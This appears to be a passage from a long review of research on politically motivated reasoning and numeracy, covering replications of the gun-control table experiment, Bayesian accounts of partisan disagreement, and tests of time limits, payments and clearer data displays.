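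This argument has some force, since researchers cannot measure how bias changes with numeracy if everyone in the sample is equally numerate. But it does not fully explain the results. Kahan's theory predicts an especially large bias among numerate partisans, and studies of educated online volunteers should include many of them. A sample with few innumerate people should therefore show a large bias that varies little from person to person. Yet Maguire and colleagues found no bias, and Connor and colleagues found one that was only just statistically significant.

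### The 2023 replication

To address the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues used AmeriSpeak, a probability panel run by the research organization NORC. NORC selects the panel's members at random from a sampling frame that represents the country, rather than relying on volunteers. Stagnaro and colleagues also consulted one of the original researchers, who agreed that the panel was representative enough. If anything, it was more representative than the original sample, which Kahan and colleagues describe only as "nationally diverse".

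In January 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each of 2,355 participants to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on the topic and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. The table used the same numbers as the original study, and the researchers again varied which answer was correct.

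People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the bias was present. Accuracy also rose with numeracy scores, at nearly the same rate whether the correct answer was congenial (coefficient 0.111) or uncongenial (0.110). The interaction between numeracy and congeniality, which measures whether numeracy amplifies the bias, was 0.002 (p = 0.94). There was also no sign of amplification among liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans considered separately.

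The 2023 study found no statistically significant interaction, and it was precise enough to rule out amplification on the scale that Kahan and colleagues reported, although it could have missed an effect about a third as large. In the original study, numeracy helped 19.5 points more with congenial tables than with uncongenial ones, slightly more than its average benefit of about 17 points across the two. The same pattern in the 2023 data would have produced an interaction of around 0.13. Some of the confidence intervals printed in the 2023 paper do not fit their coefficients, and one does not contain its own estimate, but the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way.

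A defender of the original study might object that most participants in the replication did not see the gun-control table. Stagnaro and colleagues describe their sample as twice the size of the original, but if they divided it evenly, only about 470 people read about gun control, compared with probably about 550 in the original.

The gun-control results nevertheless ran opposite to the original finding. The advantage for congenial answers was 19.2 points among people below the median in numeracy, but only 1.9 points among those above it, which is not distinguishable from zero. The interaction was −0.11 (p = 0.089), so chance could explain the apparent decline in bias, but it could not easily explain the gap between −0.11 and the roughly 0.13 we would expect from the original result.

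Of the other four topics, only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and it was not statistically significant either (p = 0.069). Since one topic out of five leaned towards Kahan's hypothesis and another leaned against it, there is little reason to think that amplification is real but limited to certain topics.

Kahan and Peters's own large replication is still evidence for the original finding. But Connor and colleagues, who were sympathetic to that finding, say that replications by other laboratories are more persuasive than a team's replication of its own work. The 2023 study, which was independent and preregistered, is the best single test of whether numeracy amplifies bias in reading the table.

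### Experiments since 2023

Two experiments in Britain found much the same. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) asked 556 people in one study and 1,198 in another about stricter rules to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Each participant then evaluated two fictitious sets of results, one in which such rules reduced emissions and one in which they increased them. Because everyone saw both, the researchers could separate two kinds of error. A person who gives the same answer to both has missed that the results point in opposite directions. Answers that also lean towards people's existing views of the rules show motivated reasoning.

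Participants' answers leaned towards their existing views, and this bias was no stronger or weaker among numerate people. It was also unrelated to how much people enjoy thinking and to a personality measure of how readily they put their own interests ahead of other people's. But numerate people were better at noticing that the two sets of results differed.

These experiments also partly answer the complaint about narrow samples. For the first study, Hutmacher and colleagues questioned 902 people about the rules beforehand, then invited supporters and opponents in numbers as even as possible. The participants were still online volunteers, however. The researchers also sorted them by opinion of the policy rather than by party, so the bias they found may not have come from group loyalty.

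The most recent American result is harder to interpret. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the original skin-cream and gun-control problems to 1,000 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found motivated numeracy when they classified people by their prior beliefs about the question, but not when they classified them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues had also tested for an effect of prior beliefs, and found that numeracy helped equally whether or not the answer matched those beliefs (p = 0.801).

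Yu and Opfer's positive finding warrants caution because they registered their plan only after collecting and analysing data from 429 people. Their sample was also unusual. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 53% to 21%, yet the participants who received the gun-control problem were on average neutral about whether gun control reduces crime. Either party affiliation was a poor guide to opinions about guns in this group, or some people answered carelessly. Either way, the failure to find an effect of political identity is weaker evidence than the 2023 result.

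Yu and Opfer also found that accuracy was 75% higher when participants saw the data as lines instead of a table. Each participant saw the same data both ways. The second version had two horizontal lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients. The green part of each line showed the share of the group in which crime or rashes decreased, and the red part showed the share in which they increased. Participants could compare the proportions by eye, without dividing 223 by 298. Since about half of all answers were correct, the 75% difference implies that people were right roughly 37% of the time with the table and 64% with the lines.

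The lines helped people find the correct answer whether it supported their politics, contradicted them or was unrelated to them. Kahan argues that people who like the easy answer don't want to look further. But the lines made the correct answer the easy one to see, and partisans then accepted it more often even when it was unwelcome.

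## Separating group loyalty from prior belief

Partisans usually dislike a finding and disbelieve it at the same time. A Republican who doubts a study in favour of gun control may be protecting his standing among other Republicans. He may also have thought for years that gun control doesn't work, so the study surprises him and he suspects an error. This doubt can be ordinary inference from a prior belief, meaning what he thought before he saw the evidence. The experiments that made motivated reasoning an influential idea had people judge studies and arguments, and mostly could not separate the effects of loyalty from those of prior belief.

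### Two studies of the death penalty

For the classic experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm opinions about the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not.

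The students first read a short summary of a study's results. They then read about its methods, what critics had said and how its authors had replied. They rated how well the researchers had done the study on a scale from −8 to 8, and the average ratings depended on which side they were on:

| What the study found | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| It deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
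| It does not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 |

After reading both studies, students who supported the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence had moved the two sides' views further apart.

After reading only the summary of the study that found no deterrence, students who supported the death penalty reported moving 0.7 points against it. After also reading the details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. This fits Kunda's view that people need material to build a justification, because the criticisms gave them some.

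Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people. Participants rated the studies much as the original participants had, and both sides again said they had become more extreme. But Guess and Coppock think this does not show polarization.

One problem is that the students themselves reported how their opinions had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization over capital punishment with such self-reports. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after the evidence has found it. Some individuals may still polarize, though Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that reading mixed evidence infrequently produced a real shift from a moderate to a more extreme position.

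The experiment also had no comparison group, because all the students read the same mixture of studies. In a sample of nearly 700 people, Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies on each side each person read. Conservatives' belief in deterrence fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each study that found no deterrence, and liberals' belief rose by about 0.3 points for each study that found deterrence. These estimates adjust for people's starting opinions.

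The same thing happened in their minimum wage experiment. Democrats who watched videos against raising the wage lowered their preferred minimum by about $1.40, and Republicans who watched videos in favour raised theirs by about 80 cents, again after adjusting for starting opinions. People can therefore rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still shift their views towards it, as Kunda's coffee drinkers did.

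### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed to find polarization because their arguments were too dull to provoke a reaction. They therefore used arguments from political parties and pressure groups such as the National Rifle Association. They ran two studies on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, and repeatedly told the students to be even-handed.

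On one subject, each student saw a board of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, and chose eight to read. On the other, each student rated the strength of four arguments for the policy and four against, while a computer secretly timed the reading. A 17-question quiz measured political knowledge, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. The researchers compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third.

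Students generally thought the arguments for their own side were stronger. In the second study, they also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments, and their thoughts about opposing arguments were mostly attacks. Knowledgeable students wrote more of these attacks and spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with. When they could choose what to read, they picked sources on their own side 70–75% of the time. A typical knowledgeable opponent of gun control read six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

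Knowledge did not always make a difference. In the first study, the least knowledgeable students were as biased as the most knowledgeable in rating the gun-control arguments.

Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after each task, so they did not have to rely on people's own reports of change. After rating arguments about affirmative action, students who began 10 points apart ended, on average, about 12.7 points apart in the most knowledgeable third and about 12 points apart in the least knowledgeable third. Knowledge mattered more when students chose their own reading. A 10-point gap then grew to 13.3 points among the most knowledgeable and shrank to 9.3 among the least. Each of these groups had only about 40 students.

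The result for chosen reading has a simple explanation, even if people weigh arguments fairly. Someone who reads six arguments on one side and two on the other has more reason to favour the first side. The mistake would be forgetting that the selection was lopsided. This is a bias in searching for evidence, so fairer weighing would not remove it. It is still a serious problem, because people with AI advisers will also choose what to ask.

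The experiment also provides little evidence about group loyalty, because Taber and Lodge sorted students by their attitude to the policy rather than by party, much as Lord and colleagues had sorted theirs by their views on the death penalty. Taber and Lodge accept that it can be rational to give heavy weight to a carefully considered opinion, and suggest that readers who take this view could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article.

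### A test of open-mindedness

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, sorted people by political side. The participants, 1,750 Americans from a YouGov sample stratified to resemble the adult population, rated the Cognitive Reflection Test as a measure of open-mindedness on a six-point scale.

Some participants read only that psychologists considered the test valid, and people on the left and right both rated it 3.0 on average. Others also read that people who accept climate change score higher on it. In that group, people on the left gave it an average of 3.5 and people on the right 2.4. Among participants who read instead that climate sceptics score higher, the order reversed, with the left at 2.6 and the right at 3.1. Neither side was clearly more biased.

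The evidence that cognitive reflection amplified this bias comes from only one of the two versions. Kahan compared people who had solved two of the test's three puzzles (about a fifth of the sample did at least that well) with people who had solved none. When participants read that sceptics score higher, the partisan gap in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points larger among those who had solved two (margin of error ±19). When they read that people who accept climate change score higher, the gap was 8 points larger (±11), so reflection may not have amplified the bias in that version. Kahan's theory does not obviously explain why reflective people would protect their identity more in one version than in the other.

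Prior belief could also explain the partisan gap. Suppose years of arguing with climate sceptics have led a liberal to think that they ignore evidence. If she then hears that sceptics do better on a test of open-mindedness, she has some reason to doubt the test, because the result conflicts with her experience. A conservative with the opposite experience has the same reason to doubt the test if it finds that sceptics do worse.

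### How fair-minded people can disagree about a study

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that random assignment does not isolate the effect of group loyalty in two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a conclusion that either suits the reader's politics or doesn't. Reversing the conclusion changes whether the reader's group would welcome it, but usually also changes whether it fits what the reader already believed. In the other, researchers attribute identical information to a political ally or an opponent. Changing the source also changes how much reason the reader has to trust it.

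A worked example shows how much disagreement prior belief can produce by itself. A believer thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and a doubter thinks it is 20% likely. Both think a new study of the claim is 50% likely to be sound. A sound study always reports the truth, while an unsound one reports "true" or "false" at random. The study then reports that the claim is false.

The believer can work out how likely the study was to report "false":

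- the study is sound and the claim is false: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10;
- the study is unsound and happens to report "false": 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The total chance of a "false" report is 0.35, of which 0.10 comes from a sound study, so the believer should now think the study is 0.10 ÷ 0.35 = 29% likely to be sound. The claim can still be true only if the study is unsound. The chance of a true claim and a "false" report was 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, so belief in the claim falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.35 = 57%.

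For the doubter, a sound study was much more likely to report "false", and the same sums give different answers:

| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim beforehand | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the study is sound, beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Belief in the claim afterwards | 57% | 8% |
| Chance that the study is sound, afterwards | 29% | 62% |

The believer trusts the study less than half as much as the doubter does, though neither is biased. Both give its report the same weight, dividing their odds on the claim by three, because the report is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Kahan has used people's ratings of evidence as a stand-in for the weight they give it, but here the ratings differ by 33 points while the weight is the same.

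The example can also imitate the death-penalty experiment. Suppose a second, independent study of the same kind reports that the claim is true. The two reports cancel out, and both people return to their original beliefs of 80% and 20%. But the believer now thinks the study supporting the claim is 53% likely to be sound and the study opposing it 13%, while the doubter thinks the reverse. Each person trusts the study that agrees with them four times as much, though neither has become more extreme.

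An apparent effect of ability can arise in the same way. If more able people held firmer beliefs, say 90% on one side and 10% on the other, the two sides would rate the first study 17% and 64% likely to be sound, respectively. The gap in trust would grow from 33 points to 48, and a researcher who knew only their party and test scores could mistake this for stronger motivated reasoning.

### What would make them move apart

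In the example, both people become less confident in the claim after the first report. The believer would become more confident only if he thought the report was more likely when the claim was true than when it was false, which would mean expecting this kind of study to be wrong more often than right.

If the believer suspected only a slant, thinking that unsound studies always report "false", his belief would still fall, though only to 67%. But if he thought that just a quarter of studies like this one were sound and that the rest came from liars who report the opposite of the truth, his belief would rise to 92%, while the doubter, who kept the original assumptions, would fall to 8%. So moving apart does not strictly prove bias either. Still, few people would say before hearing the result that a study probably reported the opposite of the truth, and someone who says so only afterwards is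 probably rationalizing.

Counting a prior belief twice can also drive people apart. Suppose the believer reads one study on each side and rates each partly by how well it fits his belief. He gives 62% to the study that supports his belief and 29% to the one that opposes it. Each rating is reasonable on its own. But if he then treats the ratings as independent evidence of the studies' quality, his belief in the claim rises from 80% to 90%. The doubter, making the same mistake, falls from 20% to 10%. This bias causes real polarization but doesn't require group loyalty, and it could also affect people who disagree about whether a diet works.

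### What remained after controlling for prior belief

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to separate the influence of group loyalty from that of prior belief. Their three studies used the standard design but statistically controlled for what people already believed about the facts in question. Between them, the studies measured cognitive reflection, verbal and numerical intelligence, science reasoning and political knowledge.

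Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no evidence that this effect was larger among more sophisticated people. Sophistication did fairly consistently magnify the effect of prior belief. The 2023 replication of the gun-control experiment also accounted for prior beliefs and found no amplification of the effect of political identity.

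A stronger effect of prior belief among able people may mean that they make better inferences. In the example, someone who did not think about what the report implied would rate the study 50% sound whatever it said, while someone who thought it through would rate it 29% or 62% sound. The effect may also mean that able people are better at finding faults in whatever contradicts them, which is confirmation bias. The effect alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

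Controlling for prior beliefs can leave the estimated effect of identity too large or too small. A few survey questions cannot capture everything a person believes about a subject, including how far they trust the people who study it, so some of the remaining effect may come from beliefs the researchers did not measure. The estimate could also be too small, because past loyalty may have produced the prior beliefs. If a Democrat spent twenty years dismissing studies that Democrats dislike, controlling for her present beliefs removes the results of the process that Kahan wants to explain.

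Kahan has a good reason to suspect that loyalty shapes prior beliefs. The blog post *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* quotes his observation that people's positions on unrelated facts come in packages. Someone's view of nuclear waste predicts their view of whether the death penalty deters murder, although the two have no logical connection. Isolated prior beliefs would not line up like this. But people who trust the same newspapers and friends could acquire the whole package without distorting any evidence. The packages therefore show that groups influence what people believe, but not that people reason in order to stay loyal.

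### Measuring how far beliefs move

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues compared people's changes in belief with those Bayes' theorem requires, instead of using ratings of evidence. They recruited 501 Americans for one study and 1,004 for another through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, and half of each group were true. One false statement was that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation goes to charitable causes.

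After judging a statement, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the first study, they knew this signal was right two times out of three. After judging all 16 statements, they judged each one again. Someone who first gave a statement a 60% chance of being true and then saw "TRUE" should have ended at 75%, because the signal doubles the odds from 3:2 to 3:1. A politically biased person would move too far after welcome signals or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

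In both studies, people who did better on a seven-question test of cognitive reflection ended closer to the correct answer. The correlation between test scores and the size of the error was small, at about −0.2. It was weaker still when the researchers measured the error as a ratio, and in the first study chance could explain that weaker result. In a version that hid the signals, reflective people were no closer to the benchmark than others, so their advantage seems to have come from using the signals and not just from giving steadier answers.

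Reflective people treated welcome and unwelcome signals about equally, while less reflective people tended to move further than they should towards the other side. As a result, reflective people responded more strongly to welcome signals relative to unwelcome ones than less reflective people did, and this difference was statistically significant in both studies. The difference looks at first like evidence of amplification, but it arose because reflective people were less biased.

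Less reflective people appeared to favour their opponents, which would be odd if real. Tappin and colleagues suggest that these participants may simply have answered less consistently. People tend to start with high ratings for statements that suit their party and low ratings for those that don't. Those ratings have more room to move towards the middle of the scale than away from it, so random variation in the second answer can look like a concession to the other side.

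The second study let participants disagree about how reliable the signals were. They knew only that the signals were right more often than not, and after each one they estimated how often. The researchers calculated the correct answer from each person's own estimate. This avoids treating sincere distrust of the signals as bias, but if someone lowered her estimate because a signal was unwelcome, the calculated answer would shift too, and she would appear unbiased. The first study avoids this problem because it fixed the reliability at two thirds for everyone.

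A more important limit of both studies is that the evidence was a single word on a screen, with no method to criticize and no author to distrust. If able people protect their beliefs by finding flaws, as Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students seemed to do, these experiments gave them few flaws to find. Tappin and colleagues also point out that their statements, though partisan, were not about long-established disputes such as gun control. The experiments show that reflective partisans can update well when evidence is simple and clearly reliable, but they are weaker evidence about how the same people would respond to a forty-page report.

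### Intelligence and favouring one's own side

*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test ideas in favour of one's existing opinions. It found that the size of the bias had very little to do with intelligence.

Stanovich and colleagues explain this by separating intelligence from the habit of questioning one's own view. Intelligence tests score people on solving set problems, so they mainly measure how well people reason once they are trying. They do not measure whether people would think to look for objections to their existing beliefs.

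Their definition of myside bias does not distinguish group loyalty from prior belief. Their finding still agrees with one result in *Rethinking the link*, where political identity influenced more and less sophisticated people about equally. It agrees less well with the finding that sophistication magnified the effect of prior beliefs. The results may differ because of the tasks or because of what counts as bias. If a measure counts any influence of prior belief as bias, people who use their prior beliefs correctly will be scored as biased.

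### When more evidence would help

The distinction matters in practice because enough good evidence will change a prior belief. If the believer in the worked example reads four independent studies that all report the claim false, his confidence falls from 80% to 57%, then 31%, 13% and 5%. By then the doubter is below 1%, and the two nearly agree. Even someone who begins 99.9% sure needs only seven such studies to think the claim more likely false than true. A person who gives no weight to unwelcome studies, because accepting them would mean breaking with the party, stays at 80% however many he reads.

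But distrust of a source can look like loyalty. Suppose all the studies come from one institute. The believer thinks it is 50% likely that the institute is honest, and that if it isn't, it will always report "false". Its first report lowers his belief to 67%. Every later report leaves it there, because a dishonest institute would have published those too. An observer might conclude that he can't be persuaded, when a report from another source could still change his mind.

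One way to tell sincere doubt from group loyalty is to ask people to judge a source and its methods before they know the result. A sincere doubter can say in advance what would persuade them and should accept it when it arrives, whereas someone protecting a loyalty will tend to find a flaw only after seeing the result, and then find another in the next source. An AI adviser could give sincere doubters the independent evidence they lack, as long as it does not choose that evidence to please them, since an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a user who follows Bayes' theorem perfectly. A loyal party member is held back by what they would lose if seen agreeing with the evidence, and more studies do not reduce that loss.

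## Experiments that change how much or how well people reason

Some experimenters change how people reason, for instance by giving some of them more time, a cash reward or help with the arithmetic, rather than comparing more able people with less able ones. They can then test whether accuracy improves and whether bias shrinks. Bias here is the advantage that a congenial answer has over an uncongenial one.

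### More time to judge headlines

If careful thought mostly serves to defend one's own side, people in a hurry should be less partisan. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this prediction by asking 1,012 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether 16 political headlines from social media were accurate. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each group had equal numbers favoring each party.

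About 600 participants answered twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to remember a pattern of five dots, which left less mental capacity for careful thought. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. The other participants answered only once, with no time limit.

With time to think, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. They were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, but this preference did not differ significantly between quick and slow answers (p = 0.96). People with higher cognitive reflection were better at telling true headlines from false ones even when they had only seven seconds, and extra time increased this advantage.

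A quick first answer also had a lasting effect. On uncongenial headlines, people who had already answered in a hurry gave less accurate final answers than people who answered only once, accepting more of the false headlines and fewer of the true ones. Similarly, Kunda's review reports that expecting to justify a judgement did not help people who had already seen the evidence. An AI adviser may therefore do more good before its user has taken a position than afterwards.

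Haste also reduces accuracy in daily life. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants rated current headlines on their phones throughout the day. A seven-second limit made them believe false headlines more but did not change their belief in true ones.

### More time to judge climate arguments

*Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) used a harder test than fabricated headlines, many of which look doubtful to anyone who stops to think, whatever their politics. In two studies, 1,007 and 1,266 Americans rated their agreement with six arguments about climate change from 0 to 100. Three supported the scientific consensus and three opposed it, for example by claiming that recent warming is within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. None of the six mentioned a party or politician.

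Some participants had to remember a dot pattern and answer within 28 seconds, about the average time pretest participants took just to read an argument. The others had no limit. The researchers also asked whether participants believed that humans are changing the climate and, in the second study, how serious they thought the risk was. This let them separate prior belief from party, since most Republicans in both studies accepted human-caused climate change.

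The table shows how many points higher or lower agreement with the sceptical arguments was among people who had time to think.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who accepted climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| Everyone who doubted it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who doubted it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Once the researchers controlled for prior belief, neither study showed any sign that extra thought made people rely more on their party (p = 0.77 and p = 0.79), although it had seemed to without that control. Republicans who accepted climate change used the extra time to reject arguments that many in their party would have welcomed. But participants who doubted climate change, about 15% of the total, moved further from the scientific consensus.

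Extra time to think had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the arguments supporting the consensus. Bago and colleagues suspected that people already knew these arguments and had responses prepared. They asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was, and found that extra thought strengthened the influence of prior belief most when an argument was unfamiliar. They consider this indirect evidence that people were not merely defending their beliefs, because people doing so should put the most effort into familiar arguments, where their beliefs are probably strongest. This evidence is weak, though, because someone practised at defending a belief would also have responses prepared for familiar arguments and need no extra time. The researchers accept that they could not tell from their experiments whether people were rationalizing or honestly trying to be accurate, though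 they think the second is more likely.

The headline and climate results may both arise because people with time to think can compare a claim with what they already believe. Democrats and Republicans both know enough to doubt many fabricated headlines, so thinking makes both groups more accurate. Their beliefs about the climate differ, so the same comparison moves their judgements apart. If so, the effect of extra thought on a committed group depends largely on how good its existing beliefs are. However, the climate studies measured agreement with arguments and do not show that anyone's view of climate change became more extreme.

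A Swedish experiment added time pressure to the task of reading tables like the one about gun control. The 1,211 participants read one table on refugees and crime, one on gender quotas and company performance, and one on a skin lotion. People who felt more like Swedes than world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely than the others to see that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees. People who put equality before free choice in hiring were 13 points less likely to see that companies with quotas had done worse. Neither national identity nor views on hiring affected answers about the lotion.

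A 45-second time limit made people less accurate on both political tables but did not clearly change the bias, which was if anything slightly smaller with the limit. The limit was mild, since the typical participant took 32 seconds with it and 56 without. More numerate people showed less bias about refugees and more about quotas. These results are hard to interpret because each table came in only one version, so nobody saw the same numbers supporting the opposite conclusion.

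### Paying people to be right

A partisan who gives the wrong answer about a table may have misread it, read it correctly but preferred not to say so, or had no idea and guessed in his side's favour. Only misreading would mean that politics distorted what he learned from the numbers.

Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, used a payment to test whether people misread the numbers or misreported what they had learned from them. Participants read the gun-control table, and after it disappeared, a random half were told that a correct answer would earn them ten cents. The offer came too late to change how they had read the numbers, so any improvement had to come from what they chose to report. The researchers kept the sum small because a large one might have led participants to suspect that the answer they disliked was correct.

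Among the numerate participants in their first two studies, these were the percentages who answered correctly:

| | Uncongenial, unpaid | Uncongenial, paid | Congenial, unpaid | Congenial, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of concealed handguns | 41% | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| Supporters of concealed handguns | 43% | 40% | 55% | 54% |

When payment gave them a reason to report honestly, opponents of concealed handguns lost their bias, but supporters did not. A third study, with a more representative sample, gave everyone results that went against their views. Payment again seemed to help opponents, though less (from 26% to 33% correct), and made no difference to supporters. It is unclear why the two groups differed. If we weight them equally in the first two studies, payment cut the average bias from about 13 points to 5, but the margin of error on that change is about 11 points, so it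 could be zero.

According to Khanna and Sood, paying people to report findings accurately when those findings conflicted with their views also made them more biased in judging whether the study was credible. They acknowledged what the table showed but doubted the research behind it. Evidence received this way may be little more likely to change policy than if people had misread the table.

In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) gave 3,050 American adults a table on whether COVID-19 cases rose or fell in cities that required masks. Before showing the table, in May 2021, they told about two thirds of participants that a correct answer would earn them a dollar, so the payment could improve how people read the table as well as how they reported what it showed.

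The dollar did not make people more accurate, and about 42% answered correctly with or without it. A reward gives people a reason to look harder, but they still have to know to compare proportions. In keeping with this, payment seemed to help numerate people slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Payment may have reduced bias, although the paper reports no significant reduction. For someone of average numeracy, the published coefficients imply a bias of about 11 points without payment and 3 with it. The margin of error on this reduction is about 10 points, so payment may have removed most of the bias or none of it. The estimated reduction is close to the average in Khanna and Sood's experiments, which is a reason not to dismiss incentives altogether.

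In an unplanned analysis, Chung and colleagues also compared the effect of payment on liberals and conservatives. Payment appeared to reduce bias among conservatives by 24 to 30 points and to increase it by 15 points among numerate liberals. In Khanna and Sood's gun experiments, payment helped the more liberal camp. Because these results conflict, I would not read much into either pattern.

The mask experiment offers some support for motivated numeracy. Among unpaid participants, the bias was 15 points for those who scored well on the numeracy test and 4 points for those who scored badly (p = 0.07 for the difference). Among paid participants, a larger group, the figures were 9 and −1 (p = 0.02). But the unpaid participants showed bias only when they took the numeracy test after the table. If that was not chance, doing a few minutes of arithmetic first reduced bias more than being paid a dollar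 did.

### Help with the task

Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* also tested whether people become less biased when they have to consider competing interpretations. Its participants were 76 Brown University students, not the 66 mentioned earlier.

Half the students answered questions about tables and charts in the usual way. The other half first had to choose, from a list of interpretations, the one that best explained the data. For the tables, two of these interpretations described the tempting shortcuts and one described the correct comparison of ratios. Nobody told the students which was right.

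Among the more numerate students, those who saw the list had an accuracy of 68% and a bias of 3 points, compared with 43% and 25 points for those who did not. These students could apparently recognize good reasoning they had not produced themselves. An adviser that presents competing interpretations of the evidence would offer similar help.

The less numerate students also showed less bias with the list (11 points instead of 26), but their accuracy was only 13%, compared with 28% without it. A group that is nearly always wrong cannot show much bias, so the smaller bias was no improvement. Two of the interpretations made a mistake sound reasonable, and students who could not see the flaw may have found them convincing.

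Even the encouraging half of this result is tentative. Nearly all the students were liberal, and about a third of the numerate students who saw the list suspected that the study was about bias or had other suspicions about its purpose. Some may have corrected for a bias because they guessed they were being tested for it.

Drawing the data as lines helps a wider range of people. Accuracy rose from 43% with the table to 56% with the lines, an increase of about 30%. The 75% improvement reported by Yu and Opfer is an increase in the odds of a correct answer. The estimates of 37% and 64% mentioned earlier were wrong because they treated it as an increase in accuracy. The researchers had expected the lines to reduce political bias, and so to help more with gun control than with skin cream. The lines helped about equally with both (p = 0.93), so they seem to have made the task easier without making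 anyone less partisan.

Participants who saw the lines before the table read the table correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43% for those who saw the table first. Yu and Opfer hope this means that the lines taught people something. But both displays showed the same data, so some participants may have repeated an answer they had already worked out.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, compared two ways of explaining a table. They ran one experiment with 974 British participants and another with 1,004. Participants read either the skin-cream problem or a table on whether support for Islamic extremism rose in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers measured ideology with a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism and compared people who scored far above average with people who scored far below.

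Everyone first tried to read the plain table. In the first experiment, they then saw it again with a worked calculation underneath that included the percentages they needed. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but Gustafsson and colleagues found no significant reduction in bias. They suspect that many people skipped the text. The percentages they report imply that the bias fell from about 21 points to 11. That would be a useful improvement, but only 165 people in this analysis had read the political table, which is too few to tell whether it was real.

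In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages inside the table, next to the original numbers, and the bias fell substantially. Participants in the first experiment had the same information but had to find it in a paragraph of sums. The comparison suggests that people will accept an unwelcome answer only if seeing it takes almost no effort, and will otherwise fall back on their beliefs.

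Some of the improvement in these experiments may come from having a second look, because nobody saw the plain table twice. Also, not every difference between ideological groups in these tasks is political bias. In the first experiment, people high in authoritarianism were 32 points more accurate about the skin cream, a nonpolitical topic, when the correct answer was that rashes had decreased.

Other evidence on simpler presentation is mixed. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Dieckmann and others in which participants read that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were more likely, while opponents tended to favor the lower ones. This bias shrank considerably when participants saw a picture showing that the middle of the range was the most likely.

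Presenting results as percentages did not remove all the bias in Khanna and Sood's experiments on the minimum wage. Most people could read the percentage table, yet opponents of a higher minimum wage were 27 points more accurate when the result suited them, while supporters were 11 points less accurate when it suited them. Both camps did better when the data counted against raising the wage, perhaps because that version was easier or closer to what they expected. If this advantage was equal for both camps, the bias was only about 8 points.

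### What helped, and how far it carries over

Putting the percentages in the table reduced bias most clearly, and having participants choose between interpretations probably helped numerate students as well. Both gave participants the correct comparison instead of requiring them to find it. Showing lines instead of a table and giving people more time to judge headlines each made people more accurate without making them less partisan. Promising a dollar in advance did not improve accuracy and had an uncertain effect on bias. Only the climate experiments showed extra thought polarizing people, and they divided by prior belief rather than party.

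In all these experiments, the percentages provided were right and the list of interpretations included the correct one. Even so, less numerate students did badly when the list also contained plausible errors, which suggests that an adviser offering skilful but mistaken arguments could do real harm.

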